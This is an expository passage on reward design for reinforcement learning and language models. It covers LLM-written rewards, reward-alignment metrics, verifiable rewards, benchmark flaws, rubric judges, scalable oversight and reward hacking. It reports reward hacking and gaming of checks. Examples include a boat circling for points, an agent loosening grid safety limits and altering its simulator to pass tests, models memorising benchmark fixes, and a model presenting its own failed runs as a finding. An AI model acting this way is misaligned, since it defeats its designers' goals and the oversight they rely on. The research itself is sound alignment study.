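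Eureka still needs someone to supply the metric, and the search will favour any behaviour that scores well on it. In one test, people typed comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. The resulting runner was slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one with the best automatic score.

Later systems have mostly changed how the search works. Eureka always continues from the previous round's best function, so it can get stuck on an early idea. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every attempt in a tree and chooses which to develop based on both past scores and how little each branch has been explored. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores useful components separately so that a later rewrite can't lose them, and returns to the previous collection after a bad round. Its reported improvements over strong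 earlier methods, on 17 tasks, were 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. Both systems still evaluate rewards using a metric that someone else has written.

### Watching what the agent does

The humanoid that threw its package instead of pushing it was trained with a reward from Eureka. If the metric only checks whether the package reaches the target, throwing and pushing get the same score, and the component statistics may not show the difference. In June 2026, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues addressed this with Reward Design Agent, which gives the model videos of the trained agent.

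The system uses GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text. It splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it and placing both hands on it. It then writes several reward functions, each with a component for every subtask, and trains an agent on each. GPT-5 uses videos of the trained agents to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code. It repeats this for five rounds.

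In one early round, the humanoid delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 noted that the hands were barely touching the box and changed the code to multiply the reward for forward movement by the weaker of the two hands' contact scores, so forward movement earned no reward unless both hands were on the box. The humanoid was already delivering the package every time, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

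Lee, Subramanian and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 whole-body tasks for a humanoid. The instruction scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Source of reward | Tabletop: followed instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
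| Specialists' dense reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

The videos made little difference on short tabletop tasks, where there are fewer ways to reach the goal by the wrong method. On the humanoid tasks, they improved how the robot behaved but not how often it succeeded. A separate experiment on two tasks supports the idea that the videos were responsible. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks as well raised it only to 0.84.

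The instruction scores came from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which may overlook some of the same problems as GPT-5. Human ratings would be stronger evidence. The method also takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run. Subtasks can conflict too. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

### Bad drafts and better instructions

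In a May 2026 study, Wang, Tang and colleagues examined why rewards written by language models fail on tasks with sparse rewards and several ordered steps. They found two common faults. One was flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for success. In a task with a key and a locked door, one function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other was that the language model misread the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

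Much of the outcome depended on luck in the first draft. On the larger key-and-door grid, single drafts averaged a 58.3% success rate with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so some drafts worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Retraining on the same draft changed the results little.

Revising the reward after short trial runs seemed to help a great deal. On a harder task, in which the agent had to find a key in a set of rooms off a corridor, success rose from 31.2% with one draft to 86.7% with revision. But the revising model also received a list of common faults that the single-draft model didn't have. Wang, Tang and colleagues separated these effects on the same task:

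| What the model received when revising | Success on the corridor task |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 11.5% |
| Scores and a fixed list of common faults | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and an automatic diagnosis | 86.7% |

The list clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the single-draft model also received the list and a full description of the simulator. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revision after correction for multiple tests.

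It therefore makes sense to start with a complete description of the simulator, a list of common faults and several independent drafts of the reward, and to include an agent with no shaping reward as a comparison. On a small grid with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 54.4% with the revised rewards.

### Scoring a reward without training an agent

Training an agent on every draft is slow, and it mixes the quality of the reward with the luck of the learner. A quicker test is to compare how a reward and a person rank the same runs. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, does this on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

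(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. When a learned reward is compared with a known one, the known reward's ranking replaces the person's.

Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average.

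| Rank | By the reward | By a sensible person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe drive (10) | Safe drive |
| 2 | Gamble (4) | Parked |
| 3 | Parked (0) | Gamble |
| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

Four options make six pairs. Five are in the same order and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The reversed pair matters most, because this reward favors sending out a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Without the gamble, the same reward would score a perfect 1. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on which runs the designer includes, and it gives a dangerous mistake no more weight than a trivial one. An advantage is that potential-based shaping can't change it if the runs being compared start from the same situations.

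Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people tune a reward by hand. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights in a spacecraft-landing game. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time if not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

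They also turned the coefficient into a training loss for learned rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair with a confidently wrong prediction can outweigh dozens of correctly predicted ones, which is a problem if the person clicked the wrong clip. The new loss levels off, so no pair can contribute more than 2. On three simulated tasks, rewards trained with it performed as well as or better than those trained with the usual loss.

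### Preferences over imagined runs

Collecting runs for people to compare is sometimes too costly or dangerous, for example when it would mean giving patients bad insulin doses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) introduced EARS, which learns a reward without running an agent.

EARS begins with a scripted conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, Google's language model. One plays a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and of what the agent can observe, then agree on a small set of features that might matter. For setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, these could include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The models write each feature as a short program and estimate the range of its total over a run. If strictness goes from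 0 to 4 and a run has 192 steps, the total is between 0 and 768.

An imagined run is a list of such totals, drawn at random from these ranges. A person or a model then compares two lists that differ in at most two features. For example, one list might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. Some imagined runs may be physically impossible, but the answers still reveal trade-offs.

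Each answer narrows down the weights, much as in Shi and Knox's would-you-rather questions. If the answers are reliable, EARS keeps all the weights consistent with them and next asks about a pair on which those weights disagree strongly. If the answers may contain mistakes, it uses the Bradley–Terry model and chooses the pair on which ten versions of the learned reward differ most. The final reward is the weighted sum of the features at each step.

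Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and self-driving cars in motorway traffic. Each simulation had two known target rewards, and they used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely EARS matched them on 500 simulated runs.

In the first experiment, the comparisons came from the target reward itself. With 2,000 somewhat noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin targets. Using the simulator's raw measurements instead of the drafted features reduced the insulin scores to 0.44 and 0.07. EARS needed no more comparisons than methods that compared real runs.

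These scores may be somewhat inflated. The target rewards can't score imagined runs directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute scorer to the target's ranking of 500 real runs. They used the same runs to evaluate EARS, so information about the test may have leaked into the answers.

The second experiment avoids this problem and is closer to practical use. Gemini 3 read a description of the objective and made the comparisons, with each answer decided by the majority of three attempts. The alternative was to have Gemini 3 write the reward directly from the same description. Some descriptions resembled what a careful person might write. Others came from a model that had seen the target's code and were more detailed than most people could manage.

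Even the very detailed descriptions often failed to improve rewards that the model wrote directly. For the insulin target that put health first, the directly written reward scored 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the detailed one. EARS scored 0.85 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one. The detailed description mentioned a nonlinear measure of blood-sugar risk without giving its formula, which must have made the code harder to write. That can't be the whole explanation, because EARS lacked the formula too. Judging particular trade-offs may be easier for a model than choosing all the weights at once.

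Writing the reward directly worked well when the target was simple. When the target was the average speed of all vehicles, direct writing scored 1.00 with the detailed description, and EARS scored 0.97. When the traffic target also included safe distances, EARS did worse than direct writing with the realistic description, and both scored poorly with the detailed one (0.20 and 0.17). EARS also used far more model queries. No human stakeholders took part, so it is unclear whether people can make sense of imagined runs.

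### Accurate rewards that teach badly

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the learned rewards ranked runs, but didn't train agents on them because training required too many resources. A reward that is accurate on a set of test runs can still lead to bad behaviour when an agent is trained on it.

A learned reward with a small average error can still train bad behaviour, partly because training changes which runs occur. Suppose the reward is exactly right for 999 ways of delivering a parcel, each worth at most 1 point. The remaining way, throwing the parcel over the gate, is worth −5 points, but the learned reward gives it 10. The average error over all 1,000 ways is 15/1,000, or 0.015 points. But an agent trained on this reward will throw every parcel over the gate, so the error will be 15 points on every delivery. The harder an agent optimises, the more likely it is to find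 such a mistake.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank everything correctly and still be poor for training. Suppose one model scores a poor, a fair and a good answer at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, while a second scores them at 0, 1 and 0.9, reversing the best two. Common training methods strengthen an answer according to how far its score is above average, so the first model provides almost no training signal, while the second quickly trains the learner to avoid poor answers. Accuracy still matters in the long run because more accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

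There is evidence of this gap in language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test, with how much they improved a language model in training. The two were negatively correlated, so choosing the reward model with the best test score would have been a poor strategy.

Repeating the four phases of preference learning partly addresses the first problem, because people see what the agent has learned to do. Once the agent starts throwing parcels over the gate, the throws appear in the clips, and people can mark them as worse. This works only if the clips show the damage. If the camera doesn't capture what happens beyond the gate, people may keep preferring the faster delivery.

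## Rewarding work that has no simple right answer

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics and code largely because a program can check the work exactly, which lets designers avoid the mistakes of a learned reward. No program can check essays, advice or research exactly, so the reward comes from a marking scheme and a judge, which is usually another language model.

### From pass or fail to an update

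A verifier is a program that checks an answer and returns pass or fail. Training on its output is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It needs rules to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, and it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which are small programs that call the new code and check what it does. For formal mathematics, the verifier is a proof checker.

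A common way to turn these verdicts into learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms that compare several attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The algorithm then makes every word of the passing attempts a little more likely and every word of the failing ones a little less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change. If seven of the eight pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure has −2.65, so the rarer outcome has more influence per attempt.

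Every word in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training also makes a mistaken step in a passing attempt more likely. Over many thousands of problems, these effects mostly average out. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train a model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following the required format. The model's success rate on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

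### Why formal proof suits this so well

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check takes little compute, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether anyone understands it. The program applies the same rules to a textbook exercise and to a strange 10,000-line proof that no mathematician would have found, so the grader can be far less capable than the agent.

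A proof checker can accept a worthless proof if the theorem statement is flawed. For example, any claim about every even prime number greater than 2 is true, because there are no such numbers. Somebody therefore still has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

### Correct code that fails the tests

Unit tests are less reliable than they look because they cover only the cases a programmer thought to include. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, shows how much this matters. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a real bug report or request that the project's programmers had already resolved. The agent sees the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that already worked.

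OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, had at least six experienced engineers review each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

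The 59.4% applies to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used a second model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much.

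Faults like these do more harm in training than in evaluation. Suppose two of eight attempts fix a bug correctly, but only one uses the same function name as the tests. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. The other correct attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts, so the model learns to guess names. Tests that check too little are worse, because they reward an incomplete fix as much as a complete one.

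OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The top pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

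### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even flawless tests only show that code works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, whether it touches files it shouldn't, and whether it will cause trouble later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a change (accept it into the project). Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task.

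Each task has a list of criteria. A change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Programs check as much as possible. For example, the grader runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A language model judges softer qualities such as readability. To avoid penalizing harmless differences in naming, another model can adapt the tests to the agent's code before they run.

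In one task, the agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for only the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. For now, this prints the same text as using the function for every line. But if someone later changes where warnings go, the message will be split between two places. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

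I think most programmers would agree that this differs from the unmentioned function name, though a sceptic could call both hidden requirements. A careful contributor could work out the maintainer's preference from the instruction to use the function for every warning, but nobody could work out the name `get_annotation`.

Cognition's quality checks would suit any reward. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether it fails. The author also writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, though the company measured this itself. In June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in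 October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The two scores come from different versions, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

### Five criteria and a tie

For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be nothing to run at all. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions, each with a weight. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit that a landlord has kept, and a judge marks four answers:

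| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct legal deadline | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Gives the right next steps in order | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Explains what evidence to collect | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions when the advice wouldn't apply | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Is short and clear | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 55 | 90 | 85 |

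Answers A and B get the same score. A rambles and leaves things out, but a tenant who follows it will file the claim in time. B is pleasant to read but gives the wrong deadline, so a tenant who follows it may lose the money. Training on these scores won't teach the model to prefer A. Making the deadline a blocker would fix this case, since B would then score zero.

C is 2,000 words long and mentions everything, while D is a clear half-page that omits one exception. Most tenants would rather have D, but C scores higher because four criteria reward adding material and only one, worth 10 points, discourages it. A model trained on this rubric would learn to pad its answers. The designer could give more weight to brevity, or subtract points for irrelevant and false statements.

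During training, a judge model scores each attempt against the rubric, and the total score replaces the pass-or-fail reward in the GRPO formula. Partly successful answers get different scores, so the model being trained can learn from a group in which no answer is fully right.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, using medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a judge's single overall mark, training on rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench answers are marked by a model using rubrics that physicians wrote, so some of the gain there may come from learning to satisfy that style of marking. This is less likely to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have fixed answers.

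### How well model judges agree with experts

When a language model judges an agent's work, the reward is only as reliable as the model's judgments. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of it. Two weaker judges preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

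Those judge models are old, and ordinary chat is easier to judge than specialist work. *Just Ask the Model* compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics and social science papers on seven criteria with those of experts paid by The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates research. On several criteria, the model agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another. But its ratings covered a narrower range, and it did not consistently catch the problems that the experts had raised.

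GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so scores of 60, 62 and 64 produce the same update as scores of 20, 50 and 80. This makes the judge's narrow range less of a problem for training, but the division also enlarges the judge's random errors. Errors of two points make little difference to the second set of scores but can change the order of the first.

RAND, a research organisation, compared five methods of marking with a model and a rubric on four sets of work that experts had already graded. One method gives the model the whole rubric, and another splits it into separate criteria. RAND did this because it considered existing model judges biased, easily thrown off and likely to disagree with experts, especially in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. A developer should therefore collect some expert marks for the actual task before training on a judge's marks, since high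 agreement on chatbot conversations doesn't show that the judge can mark a chemistry protocol.

### Written principles as the standard

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work, but a short list of general principles can cover questions that nobody anticipated. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used such a list at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revised answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers, judging each pair by a randomly chosen principle. These comparisons replaced human judgements of harmlessness in ordinary preference learning, while people still judged helpfulness.

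People can read and dispute a list of principles more easily than thousands of separate human choices. But a principle leaves more for the judge to decide than a rubric does. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" can conflict when someone shares a bad poem the night before a reading. The judge has to decide how much criticism a good response should include, and its tendencies become part of the reward without appearing in the principles. Worked examples would help, though with enough of them the list starts to turn back into a set of rubrics.

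### A more capable overseer

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on making AI systems do what people intend, considered how to reward an agent in settings with no simple goal. He assumed that a second agent, the overseer, was smarter than the first and made good decisions. The overseer could study a record of everything the agent did, for as long as necessary, and score the agent's behavior between 0 and 1. The problem was to design the scoring so that the agent's best strategy was to behave well.

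Rewarding this kind of work is difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent is asked to paint an original picture and instead alters an existing one. The agent needs only one picture to copy from, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. The overseer needs to know more than the agent about whether the work is good, and being smarter doesn't guarantee that, because the agent knows how it produced the work.

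Christiano suggested letting the overseer see how the agent reached its result, or training the agent to explain its work in whatever way most helps the overseer. The second idea creates a conflict of interest, because an agent that copied a painting will get a lower score for its picture if it reveals the copying. The designer therefore has to reward the explanation separately.

Having the agent imitate the overseer avoids scoring, but it can fail when the agent is less skilled than the overseer. Suppose the overseer stacks blocks quickly and the tower falls 1% of the time, while a clumsier agent working at that speed always knocks it over. The agent should work slowly, but it won't learn this by imitation because the overseer never works slowly. Inferring a reward from the overseer's behaviour doesn't solve this either, because watching the overseer build fast, stable towers doesn't show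 how much speed the overseer would give up for stability.

Using a model to judge work against a rubric is a version of Christiano's scoring, though often without the assumption that the judge is smarter than the agent. When the agent becomes better than its grader, proof checkers still work, and so do tests of outcomes that anyone can observe, such as whether a bridge stands. For advice or research, researchers usually hope that people with AI assistance can judge work they couldn't have produced.

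In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks by running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The agent-assisted review found most of the broken tasks, but it seems to have been weakest at identifying this fault, which is the most harmful in a training reward because it lets incomplete work pass.

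### Checking the scores against real work

Benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to mark, so a high score may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving models some of its own jobs, including planning research and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the real work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, according to Hong's report for Epoch in November 2026.

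The index and the work tasks also diverged the previous month, but in a different way. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 below it. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both averaged 65% on the work tasks. That round had only 11 tasks, so chance could account for part of any difference. Still, neither month's comparison supports using the index to choose between leading models for a particular job.

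The average can mislead too. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because every one of those pieces of work would have gone back for revision. A model may also earn its points on the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A rubric might give such a report credit for a tidy chart and clear prose even though its conclusion is wrong. The average can also understate what models can do, because Epoch removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

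In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The project counts only if the agent's work is at least as good, with no partial credit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the increase isn't due to the models alone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that such projects are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, and that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

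Hong's results are a reason for caution about using models to replace hand grading, which is slow and expensive. The models preferred their own output to better work by people, so their grades would have understated the gap between their work and an employee's.

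## What happens when a vague goal is optimised hard

A judge's score, a set of unit tests and a count of parcels at the door all stand in for something the designer cares about more. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

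A designer chooses a proxy reward because it agrees with the true objective on ordinary behaviour, which is usually the only behaviour the designer has seen. Training then searches for whatever behaviour earns the most proxy reward. That may be something nobody has seen before, and the proxy may not agree with the true objective there.

### The boat in the lagoon

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

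The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets again and again, reaching each one just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

For ordinary players, score and progress rise together, because a boat that gets further passes more targets. The scoring didn't need to depend on finishing, since people who play a racing game already intend to race, but the agent had only the score to guide it. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as in the corridor where stepping back and forth earned more than reaching the goal.

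Clark and Amodei suggested using demonstrations, human feedback or a "common sense" reward learned from many similar games. They also noted a risk with the last idea: an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might act as if the penalty were small everywhere.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever route the training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing J for a policy's expected return, this means that for some policies π and π′:

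J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same return when one has a higher true return.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because no increase in the robot's reward makes the house worse, though the robot may neglect the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

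Ignoring differences between rooms can also cause trouble. Counting clean rooms is a safe proxy if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, counting rooms ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples allow only a few fixed policies. Safe proxies almost disappear once policies can involve chance, as three ways of delivering parcels show:

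| Policy | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: prompt and intact | 10 | 1 |
| B: late but intact | 6 | 0 |
| C: lost | 0 | 0 |

The proxy rewards only prompt delivery. It gives B and C the same reward, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two of these policies. A reversal appears if we add a policy that tosses a coin before each trip and follows A on heads and C on tails. This policy has a true value of 5 and a proxy reward of 0.5, so the proxy ranks it above B even though B is better.

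Giving B a reward of 0.5 doesn't solve the problem. A policy that follows A 55% of the time and C otherwise earns 0.55, more than B, but its true value is 5.5, less than B's 6. If B's reward is above 0.6, some mixture of A and C has a higher true value than B but earns less. The only safe reward for B is 0.6, which makes the proxy equal to the true value divided by 10.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent can choose from all policies, including those that involve chance, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies as the true reward does or give them all the same return (unless the true reward gives all policies the same return). The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

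They proved that every finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out some very simple cases. For example, if there are only two policies and one is truly better, a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally.

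This definition of hacking is very strict because a reversal counts even if the difference is tiny or training would never find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would be enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice.

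*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary usage. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The boat in the lagoon clearly qualifies if the base policy is ordinary human play.

### Rising reward, falling quality

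In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how proxy and true reward diverge in language models. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to provide the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against these proxies.

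As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising. The true score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. One of their methods generated n answers to a question and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The change in true score closely followed this formula:

change in true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β describe how useful the proxy is at first and how quickly that usefulness declines. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting value at d = 4. Larger reward models and more preference data made the decline less severe.

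Also in 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt's *The effects of reward misspecification* examined what happens as agents become more capable. They wrote proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, by Skalse and colleagues' count.

One environment was a motorway junction, where the true objective was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from the side road, but larger ones learned to stop it from merging, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast. Blocking the car can raise the average speed. For example, if nine cars travel at 100 km/h and a tenth stands still, the average is 90 km/h, but if merging slows all ten to 80 km/h, the average is 80 km/h.

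A modest increase in capability sometimes led to a different strategy and a sharp fall in true reward, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

Later work suggests that hacking is less automatic than these experiments might imply. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models tended not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

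### When patching the reward isn't enough

Most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and a designer who notices one can usually correct the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, gives mathematical conditions under which this approach fails. In its model, the reward depends only on outcomes, the designer sets it in advance, and a very capable agent maximises it.

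The paper's example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

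The paper compares this kind of failure with simple incompetence. A robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but safe. A supremely capable robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold set between these two outcomes.

To keep the agent above that threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

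D / p

D depends on the safety threshold and on how well the agent would do by maximising an arbitrary reward. In typical cases, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify an acceptable outcome. For each possible outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The paper calls the highest of these chances p. If p is one in a million, the designer in effect needs a list of about a million acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

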